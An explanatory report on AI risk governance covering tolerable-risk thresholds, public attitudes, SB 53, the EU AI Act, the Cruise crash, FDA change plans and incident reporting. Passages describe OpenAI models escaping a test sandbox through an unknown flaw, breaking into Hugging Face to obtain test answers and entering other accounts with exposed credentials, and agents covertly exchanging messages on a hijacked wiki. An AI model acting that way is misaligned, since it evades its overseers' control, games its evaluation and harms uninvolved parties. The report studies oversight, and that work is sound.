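Two engineers can agree on every measurement in the warehouse and still disagree about whether the scanners are needed. With the AI detector alone, each worker has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by a vehicle. One engineer thinks this is acceptable in a paid job, and the other thinks nobody should face more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance a year at work. Testing the detector again would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much risk is acceptable.

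Every criterion for tolerable risk requires a value judgement. Applying ALARP requires a monetary value for averting a death and a disproportion factor, and someone has to decide where to set a numerical limit. Anyone who compares driverless cars with human drivers has to choose which drivers to compare them with, and whether passengers may gain at the expense of pedestrians. A capability threshold depends on which harms count as severe, and a ban depends on which practices lawmakers consider wrong regardless of their benefits.

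Value judgements also affect the tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 such tasks, fails 20 and refuses 30. It scores 80% if refusals count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 71% if the testers leave them out. If strict safeguards are required at 75%, the model needs them only when refusals count as successes. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, but it reflects a view that underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. Martino Lena objects that nothing in OpenAI's document distinguishes the rule from a technical choice.

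### Who could make the judgement

At present, the developer usually decides whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act leaves the first judgement to the provider.

Standards bodies could set a tolerable level of risk for a whole industry, but the draft European standard EN 18228 leaves the choice to providers. Standards committees are also not well suited to making moral decisions, because their members are mostly technical experts. Companies with products to sell are also more likely than the people affected by those products to pay for someone to attend.

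Regulators are more independent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena points out that the office still has to rely largely on criteria the developers wrote. Lena proposes that the office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where someone has to make a value judgement. Developers would still make the choices, but they would have to explain each one, and the office could see which companies consistently chose differently from the rest.

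Legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public, and in the EU they have banned nine AI practices. But they cannot vote on every model, and a law can take years to pass. Courts can apply a general law to a particular case, but usually only after something has gone wrong. For example, Britain's test of gross disproportion comes from a judgment made after a miner had died.

The people who bear the risk rarely make the decisions. British employers must consult workers on health and safety, so the warehouse workers would at least be able to ask for scanners. People exposed to the risks of a general-purpose model have no equivalent right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* checked whether developers had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable levels of risk. It found no evidence of either for one company and gave that company a score of 0%.

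### Voluntary, dreaded and unfamiliar risks

If the public did have a say, it would probably not judge risks by expected deaths alone. The engineer Chauncey Starr examined this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), using accident statistics rather than asking people what they would accept. He assumed that society had arrived at roughly acceptable levels of risk by trial and error, so the statistics would reveal them. For activities such as skiing, driving and flying, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with an estimate of the benefit.

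Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose an activity than when someone else imposes it on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. By comparison, the British limit on the risk of death is only ten times stricter for members of the public than for workers.

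One weakness of the method is that people may put up with a risk without accepting it, because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Starr's imposed risks also differed from his chosen ones in other ways. For example, skiers have more control over their risk than people living near a nuclear power station.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. Most of the ratings fell into two groups. *Dread* covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears the risk and who benefits. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation of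 it.

Experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths much more closely than lay people's did. In a list of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the most dangerous, while experts ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked them 7th.

AI has several of the characteristics that Slovic describes. A general-purpose model is new, its workings are hard to observe, and most people have no control over how developers build it. Driving is familiar, but a passenger in a driverless taxi gives up control of it.

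Studies of automated driving fit this pattern. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which people demanded that automated drivers be substantially safer than human ones. Most people also think they drive better than average, so a promise to beat the average driver does not impress them. However, a 2018 study found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. This may be partly because they already have no control over the cars around them.

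### How much AI risk people say they would accept

Few surveys ask about tolerable risk directly. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports one that did, with 933 Australian respondents. In it, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. This answer costs a respondent nothing, so the questions with a trade-off are more informative:

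- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The second answer is striking because a person who cared only about living longer should accept the offer. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and the catastrophe would kill everyone at once. Accepting gives a 99% chance of 60 more years, or 59.4 years on average. Those who refuse must be considering something else, perhaps their children and later generations, or the fact that others have not agreed to the gamble. Some may not believe the promise.

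Britain limits the risk of death for a member of the public to 1 in 10,000 a year, which adds up to about 1% over a century. A regulator that applied this limit to a catastrophe would therefore allow roughly the risk that half of these Australians refused. Those who refused may accept a 1% risk of dying in separate accidents even though they reject a 1% risk of everyone dying together.

The figure of 4,000 in Noetel's title is less informative. Noetel compares about 150 deaths a year in commercial aviation with experts' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and likens the AI risk to five airliners crashing every day. Averaged over many possible futures, deaths may be that high, but in most of those futures no catastrophe happens.

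American polls are harder to interpret because the wording varies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents are concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reads this as a lack of concern, though some voters may doubt that their vote would make a difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop.

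AI researchers are more optimistic than the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers worldwide with a 2023 survey of the British public.

| | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

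The two groups disagreed mainly about the benefits. Both chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. These answers are more than two years old, and most of the people invited did not respond, so they may not represent researchers' views today.

Experts also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it.

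Estimating a risk is different from deciding whether it is acceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on how severe various harms would be over five years and who should be responsible for reducing them. Their answers do not settle how much harm to tolerate. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, based on a survey about AI and national security, comes closer to addressing that question. In that survey, 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above a threshold they would set themselves.

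Developers mostly show how much risk they tolerate by what they do. Noetel reports that AI researchers and company heads have put the risk of catastrophe at between 2% and 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people inside a laboratory can use a figure of 10% to express great uncertainty, but that hardly anyone would accept aircraft, medicines or nuclear plants that were so dangerous. By Starr's reasoning, company heads who believe such figures and keep building must find the risk acceptable. They could reply that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so stopping would barely reduce the risk.

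### Should regulators follow public perception?

Critics of relying on public perception point out that fear can lead people to make more dangerous choices. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they drove instead of flying. A city that banned driverless taxis after one widely reported crash could make the same mistake. Critics also object that perception changes with the news, which makes it a poor basis for safety rules that have to last for years. The American judge Stephen Breyer argued in 1993 that a small group of expert officials, protected from political pressure, should set priorities so that money goes where it saves the most lives.

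Slovic disagrees that the public is simply misinformed. People often know roughly which hazards kill the most, but they also care about control, fairness and the chance of disaster, which a count of expected deaths omits. The warehouse workers might reasonably accept a higher risk from a vehicle they drive than from a self-driving one that passes them.

People can also be right to react strongly to an accident in which nobody dies. Suppose most engineers are 90% sure that a new kind of system has a serious failure once in 1,000 years, but think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 10 years. If a serious failure happens in the first year, the chance that the system is the dangerous kind rises from 10% to about 92%:

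(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.92

People rarely learn much about risk from a car crash, because they already know how often cars crash. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the damage was a poor measure of how much people learned about the risk.

Regulators can respond differently to mistaken beliefs and to values. A pedestrian who thinks that Waymo's cars injure people more often than human drivers do is mistaken, as the crash record shows, and a regulator that gave in to her mistake would probably cause more deaths. She might also object that nobody asked her before testing the cars on her street. Crash data can't settle whether she should have been asked, so a regulator that ignored this objection would be making a moral choice on her behalf and presenting it as a scientific one.

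*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that nobody can say whether an AI system is safe enough until society has settled how much risk it will accept in return for the benefits, and finds that this discussion has hardly begun. Without that discussion, the paper warns, developers can use the language of safety engineering to support claims that nobody can check.

### The case for and against developers' discretion

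One approach is to let developers decide how to manage risk, because they know their own models best, learn about new dangers first and can act within days, whereas a standard or a law usually takes years. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, which the government can check and use for later laws. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

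The main argument against developers' discretion is that they profit from a model while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion in profit but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The developer is worth $500 billion and cannot lose more than that.

| | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Developer's profit | $2 billion |
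| Developer's expected loss from the catastrophe | $0.5 billion |
| Total expected loss from the catastrophe | $10 billion |

The developer gains $1.5 billion on average, even if it estimates the risk perfectly and knows it would have to pay compensation. If the model's users gain less than $8 billion, society as a whole loses. A safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to society but would save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a company that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

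Many people who run AI companies care about more than money, and some have delayed releases at considerable cost. But the public cannot choose who runs these companies, and a careful developer may lose business to a careless one. In a 16 September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations argued that companies have repeatedly released products that endanger their users and should not set their own safety rules. They called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

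Governments have their own interests, such as economic growth and military advantage, so letting them decide does not guarantee caution. In Noetel's survey, 74% of Australians were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A government may also lack the staff to question a developer's claims.

Governments need developers' knowledge, for example to estimate the chance that a safeguard will fail, and outsiders can check such estimates. But technical knowledge gives developers no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Laux and colleagues make the same point about discrimination. That decision is better made by a body that the people at risk can vote out.

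### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's lawmakers defined catastrophic harm in SB 53, which applies thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage to a single incident. Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill with almost the same figures. Under the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a model only if it posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, for example through the creation or release of a biological weapon.

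Such figures depend on many value judgements. SB 53 treats 51 deaths and 51 serious injuries as equally catastrophic, whereas the British regulator, in its 2003 figures, valued preventing a death about 65 times as highly as preventing a serious injury. SB 53's threshold also applies to single incidents, so a model whose bad medical advice killed 1,000 people one at a time would not meet it.

The same figures have very different effects in the two texts. In California they determine which risks a company has to assess and report, so a high threshold mostly reduces paperwork. In Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may intervene, so it could not stop a release over a risk below the threshold, such as an attack causing $900 million in damage.

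Neither figure includes a probability. Almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to 51 deaths, so the effect of either threshold depends on how likely the harm has to be. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Lawmakers would have chosen the size of the catastrophe, but judges would have to decide how probable and how close it must be.

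### The contest over authority

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among the ten gaps it identified in November 2026. It concluded that the Government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must decide which risks society accepts. The Government has no general law on the most advanced models that would let it make such decisions. The AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model.

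The committee wants powers to restrict or halt deployment, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. A select committee can only recommend such changes. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and even if Parliament adopted the changes, people in Britain would still face risks from open-weight models released abroad. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

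Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led talks on a US federal bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that senators were also considering whether companies should have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The word "reasonable" would leave much of the judgement to the courts, as it does in British safety law.

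The laws and proposals differ most on who may stop a release.

| | Who judges whether a model is safe enough | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with disclosure to the public and the state | Nobody under this law |
| Senate negotiators' bill | The developer first, but who would run the tests was in dispute | The federal government, subject to appeal |
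| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, with evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The federal government, if it convinces a court |
| ARI's letter | The government, through binding standards | Left open |
| Commons committee | The Government, accountable to Parliament | The Government, under new powers |

Both the Senate negotiators' bill and Anthropic's draft would override at least some state laws. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but states could lose the power to set stricter protections for their residents. ARI and the other signatories want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic has said it will rewrite its draft's wording on state laws.

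*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Without a federal law, the states still have much of the initiative. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have already adopted frameworks similar to California's.

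## Proof before release or control throughout use?

Whoever sets the tolerable level of risk must also decide when a developer has to show that its system meets it. One view is that the developer must prove this before release. The other is that much of the risk becomes visible only in use, so the developer should release the system gradually, monitor it and correct problems as they appear.

### The case for each view

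People who encounter an unproven system take part in a test of it, usually without their consent. Supporters of proof before release add that a maker has the most reason to look for faults while it is waiting for permission to sell. After release, the system earns money and customers depend on it, so a regulator who wants to withdraw it faces much more resistance.

One argument for learning in use is that testing before release can't always show that a system is safe. Driverless cars, for example, have to be driven on public roads to cover enough miles to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

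AI medical devices can prove faulty after approval. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

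Supporters of proof before release can reply that the proof was weak, an explanation that also fits the recall figures. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Gradual release limits how many people a hidden fault can harm. By the rule of three, after *n* uses without a serious failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Another *n* uses would then cause, on average, at most about:

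n × 3/n = 3 failures

If the next stage has 10n uses, the figure is 30. Starting from 10,000 clean uses, a maker that doubles the total at each stage needs 20 stages to reach 10 billion, while one that adds ten times the total at each stage needs 6. All this assumes that later users resemble earlier ones.

Learning from failures during use suits limited harms much better than catastrophes, because even one catastrophe may be unacceptable. A city might accept a useful service that caused three broken arms, but nobody would accept one that caused three epidemics. Unfortunately, developers also learn least about catastrophes from tests before release.

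### Duties from design to withdrawal

Most regimes combine the two views and demand more at each stage of the lifecycle where more harm is possible.

| Stage | Ordinary duty | Where more harm is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Design and data | Plan for foreseeable hazards | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU must control and document the quality of their data |
| Training and internal use | Few duties specific to AI | Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice may continue only if they find the systemic risk acceptable |
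| Testing | Check that the product works | High-risk providers must test against thresholds they fixed in advance |
| Release | The maker chooses the pace | California has separate permits for driverless testing and for deployment |
| Monitoring | Respond to complaints | High-risk providers must collect data from use and reassess the risk |
| Incident reporting | None for minimal-risk AI under the EU AI Act | High-risk providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
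| Change | Test the new version | High-risk providers need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| Withdrawal | Stop selling a product known to be dangerous | California can suspend a driverless permit immediately |

The EU's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Within the single field of medical devices, American law also adds requirements as risk rises. Makers of all devices must report adverse events. Moderate-risk devices generally also go through the equivalence procedure, and high-risk ones need approval based on clinical evidence.

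In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A program that explains a leaflet to a patient would score low on both, while one that orders drugs without asking a doctor would score high. The Chamber supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

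Monitoring is difficult because most alarms are false when serious incidents are rare. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a year and 10 of these involve a serious incident. A monitor that catches all 10 but also flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless tasks would raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be real. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary from the European think tank cep, Küsters argues that nobody has yet solved this problem for oversight based on a model's reasoning.

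Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged buyers of AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital needs a way to work without the device too, because switching off a faulty AI reader may be as dangerous as leaving it on if the hospital no longer has enough radiologists to read its scans.

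### When a tolerable risk stops being tolerable

A system can pass every test, stay exactly the same and still become too dangerous.

The simplest cause of rising risk after release is growth, because total harm rises with the number of users even if each user's risk stays the same. New tools can also increase harm. A model that misreads an invoice produces a wrong summary, but once someone connects it to a bank account, the same mistake can send money to the wrong person.

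An unchanged model can also become less accurate as the world around it changes, which engineers call *drift*. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that this happens gradually as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change. Suppose an AI system that reads scans misses 5% of tumours when a hospital buys it and 10% after the hospital replaces its scanners. With 1,000 cancer patients a year, missed tumours rise from 50 to 100 a year.

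The hospital may take a long time to notice. In a month with 83 cancer patients, it would see about 8 misses instead of 4, but even at the lower rate, chance would produce 8 or more in about 1 month in 18. It may also learn of a miss only when the patient comes back ill. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, says that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event.

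New attacks raise risk faster. If a filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests and someone then publishes a trick that gets half of them through, the risk from people who use the trick rises fiftyfold almost immediately.

Under ALARP, a risk can become unacceptable because a safeguard gets cheaper. The warehouse operator could decline to buy a second set of scanners at £150,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the set becomes compulsory if its price falls to £5,000, even though the vehicles are no more dangerous.

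### The Cruise crash

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and she fell into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles. The taxi braked hard but ran over her. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, travelling 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour, according to Carscoops' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits After Robotaxi Ran Over And Dragged Pedestrian*.

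Pulling over after a crash is normally a safeguard, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. But it was the wrong response when a person was under the car.

Cruise met California DMV officials the next day. The footage the officials saw ended after the taxi first braked, and a second DMV order states that Cruise did not disclose the pullover manoeuvre. The department learned of the missing footage from federal investigators, according to Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023). Cruise replied that it had "proactively" shared the full video.

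On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The DMV can suspend permits immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could still operate cars with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage of release.

By 27 October Cruise had grounded its whole driverless fleet (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). In November it recalled 950 cars to correct how they respond after a collision. A year later it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

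Testers might never have thought of this sequence of events, which supports the case for learning from systems in use. But Cruise's other taxis stayed in service for three weeks after the crash, partly because the department had seen only part of what happened. A regulator that relies on correcting problems after release needs a way to get the evidence without depending on the company's account.

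### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA traditionally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change its device significantly generally has to make another submission. The maker of an AI device may therefore leave it unchanged even when new data could improve it.

In 2022 Congress authorised a way around this, the *predetermined change control plan*. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three main parts:

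1. The changes that the maker intends to make.
2. The methods for developing, testing and introducing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, acquire a new use or replace its model.

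*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the use of such a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

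Few makers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had one. Of the plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The FDA's full list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026 (IntuitionLabs, 2026, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*).

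Dabek and colleagues could not identify what holds makers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying. A maker that expects to replace its whole model with a better one in two years gains little from permission to retrain the old one.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add such plans to the EU's medical-device law.

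An approved plan also doesn't show when a device has become less accurate. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. In November, it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and confined them to an environment without direct internet access. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test answers.

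Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the break-in.

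OpenAI first called the more capable model "pre-release", but on 28 July, as the investigation continued, it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By then it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker and imposed stricter controls on its own infrastructure, although these slowed its research. It also promised stronger monitoring during tests and worked with two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

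Testing whether a model is dangerous can itself be dangerous, so developers should choose containment suited to the most capable model they might plausibly be testing. If they base it only on abilities they have already confirmed, it will be least adequate when the test reveals a new one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could deactivate its prototype because it controlled the computers that ran it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option.

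Suppose a new way around a model's safeguards would allow 52 extra cases of serious misuse a year. If the developer hosts the model and blocks the method within a week, about one extra case occurs. If the weights are public, the extra cases continue at 52 a year for as long as attackers keep using the model.

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer has to judge the residual risk on the assumption that some users will remove the safeguards and connect the model to better tools. It can first offer the model on its own servers to see how people misuse it, but this gives only partial evidence because users of the hosted version can't modify the weights. After publication, others may be able to reduce the risk, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, but the developer doesn't control what they do.

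Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used its own open models to contain the July attack and reconstruct what had happened. The software developer Simon Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. This is a good reason to publish models that help defenders more than attackers, but a weaker one when the developer doesn't know which side a model helps more, because it can't reverse the decision if it guesses wrong.

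### Harm before any release

Developers often use their models for months before the public can. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Internal models may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards, so a rule that applies only at release can come too late.

California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU AI Act is less clear. It applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this wording can cover a company's internal use.

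Two exceptions suggest otherwise. One excludes AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and the other excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reconciles them by treating ordinary internal use as covered, but not purely scientific use or earlier testing. On that reading, an internal model that sorts job applications could be covered, while a prototype still being tested probably would not be.

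The Code of Practice requires signatories to manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. This helps only if the Act covers the model, which is doubtful for a prototype the developer never intends to sell. Exempting early research makes sense when an experiment can't harm anyone outside the laboratory, but the July break-in harmed a company that had no part in the test.

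### What triggers a new assessment

| Regime | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | A significant change outside an authorised plan | A new submission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification that the provider did not define in advance | A new conformity assessment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New risks in data from use | A new risk evaluation by the provider |
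| EU Code of Practice | A decision to continue development, release or use | The developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| California vehicle permits | An unreasonable risk to the public | Suspension or revocation |

The first two triggers apply only when the system changes, so they don't cover drift, new attacks or cheaper safeguards. The others can cover these, but only if someone looks for them and passes on what they find.

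### Does incident reporting work?

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting for high-risk systems as an early warning system. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticised many of the definition's terms as vague.

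American state laws have a similar weakness. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in. California, New York and Illinois recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of these kinds require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

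Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under these laws. They object that a company may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the conditions for reporting are met, although reports are meant to bring such information to light.

The EU rules did better in this case. Bastians and Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (October 2026) that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident caused entirely by an unreleased prototype would be a harder case, because the Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

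That article concerns a second incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and, over two months, wrote about 18,000 posts there to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived.

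The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline of 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so neither deadline clearly applied. No reporting duty would have helped until someone at OpenAI noticed the agents.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody is harmed. They also want regular reports on models that companies use internally. If companies had to report only what a risk assessment found, they would have a reason to assess less.

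A broader duty could produce more reports than regulators can read. If twenty developers each reported one unexpected event a day, the Commission would receive 7,300 reports a year. The unit that enforces the rules had 36 people in August 2026, according to The Next Web, so each would have about 200 reports a year on top of their other work. Requiring only brief notices for most events and full reports for the most serious would reduce this burden. Singer and colleagues likewise treat how to sort incident reports as one of California's main decisions in implementing SB 53.

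Companies also need a reason to report incidents candidly, because where reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses an incident invites more scrutiny than one that does not. The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Under its reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.
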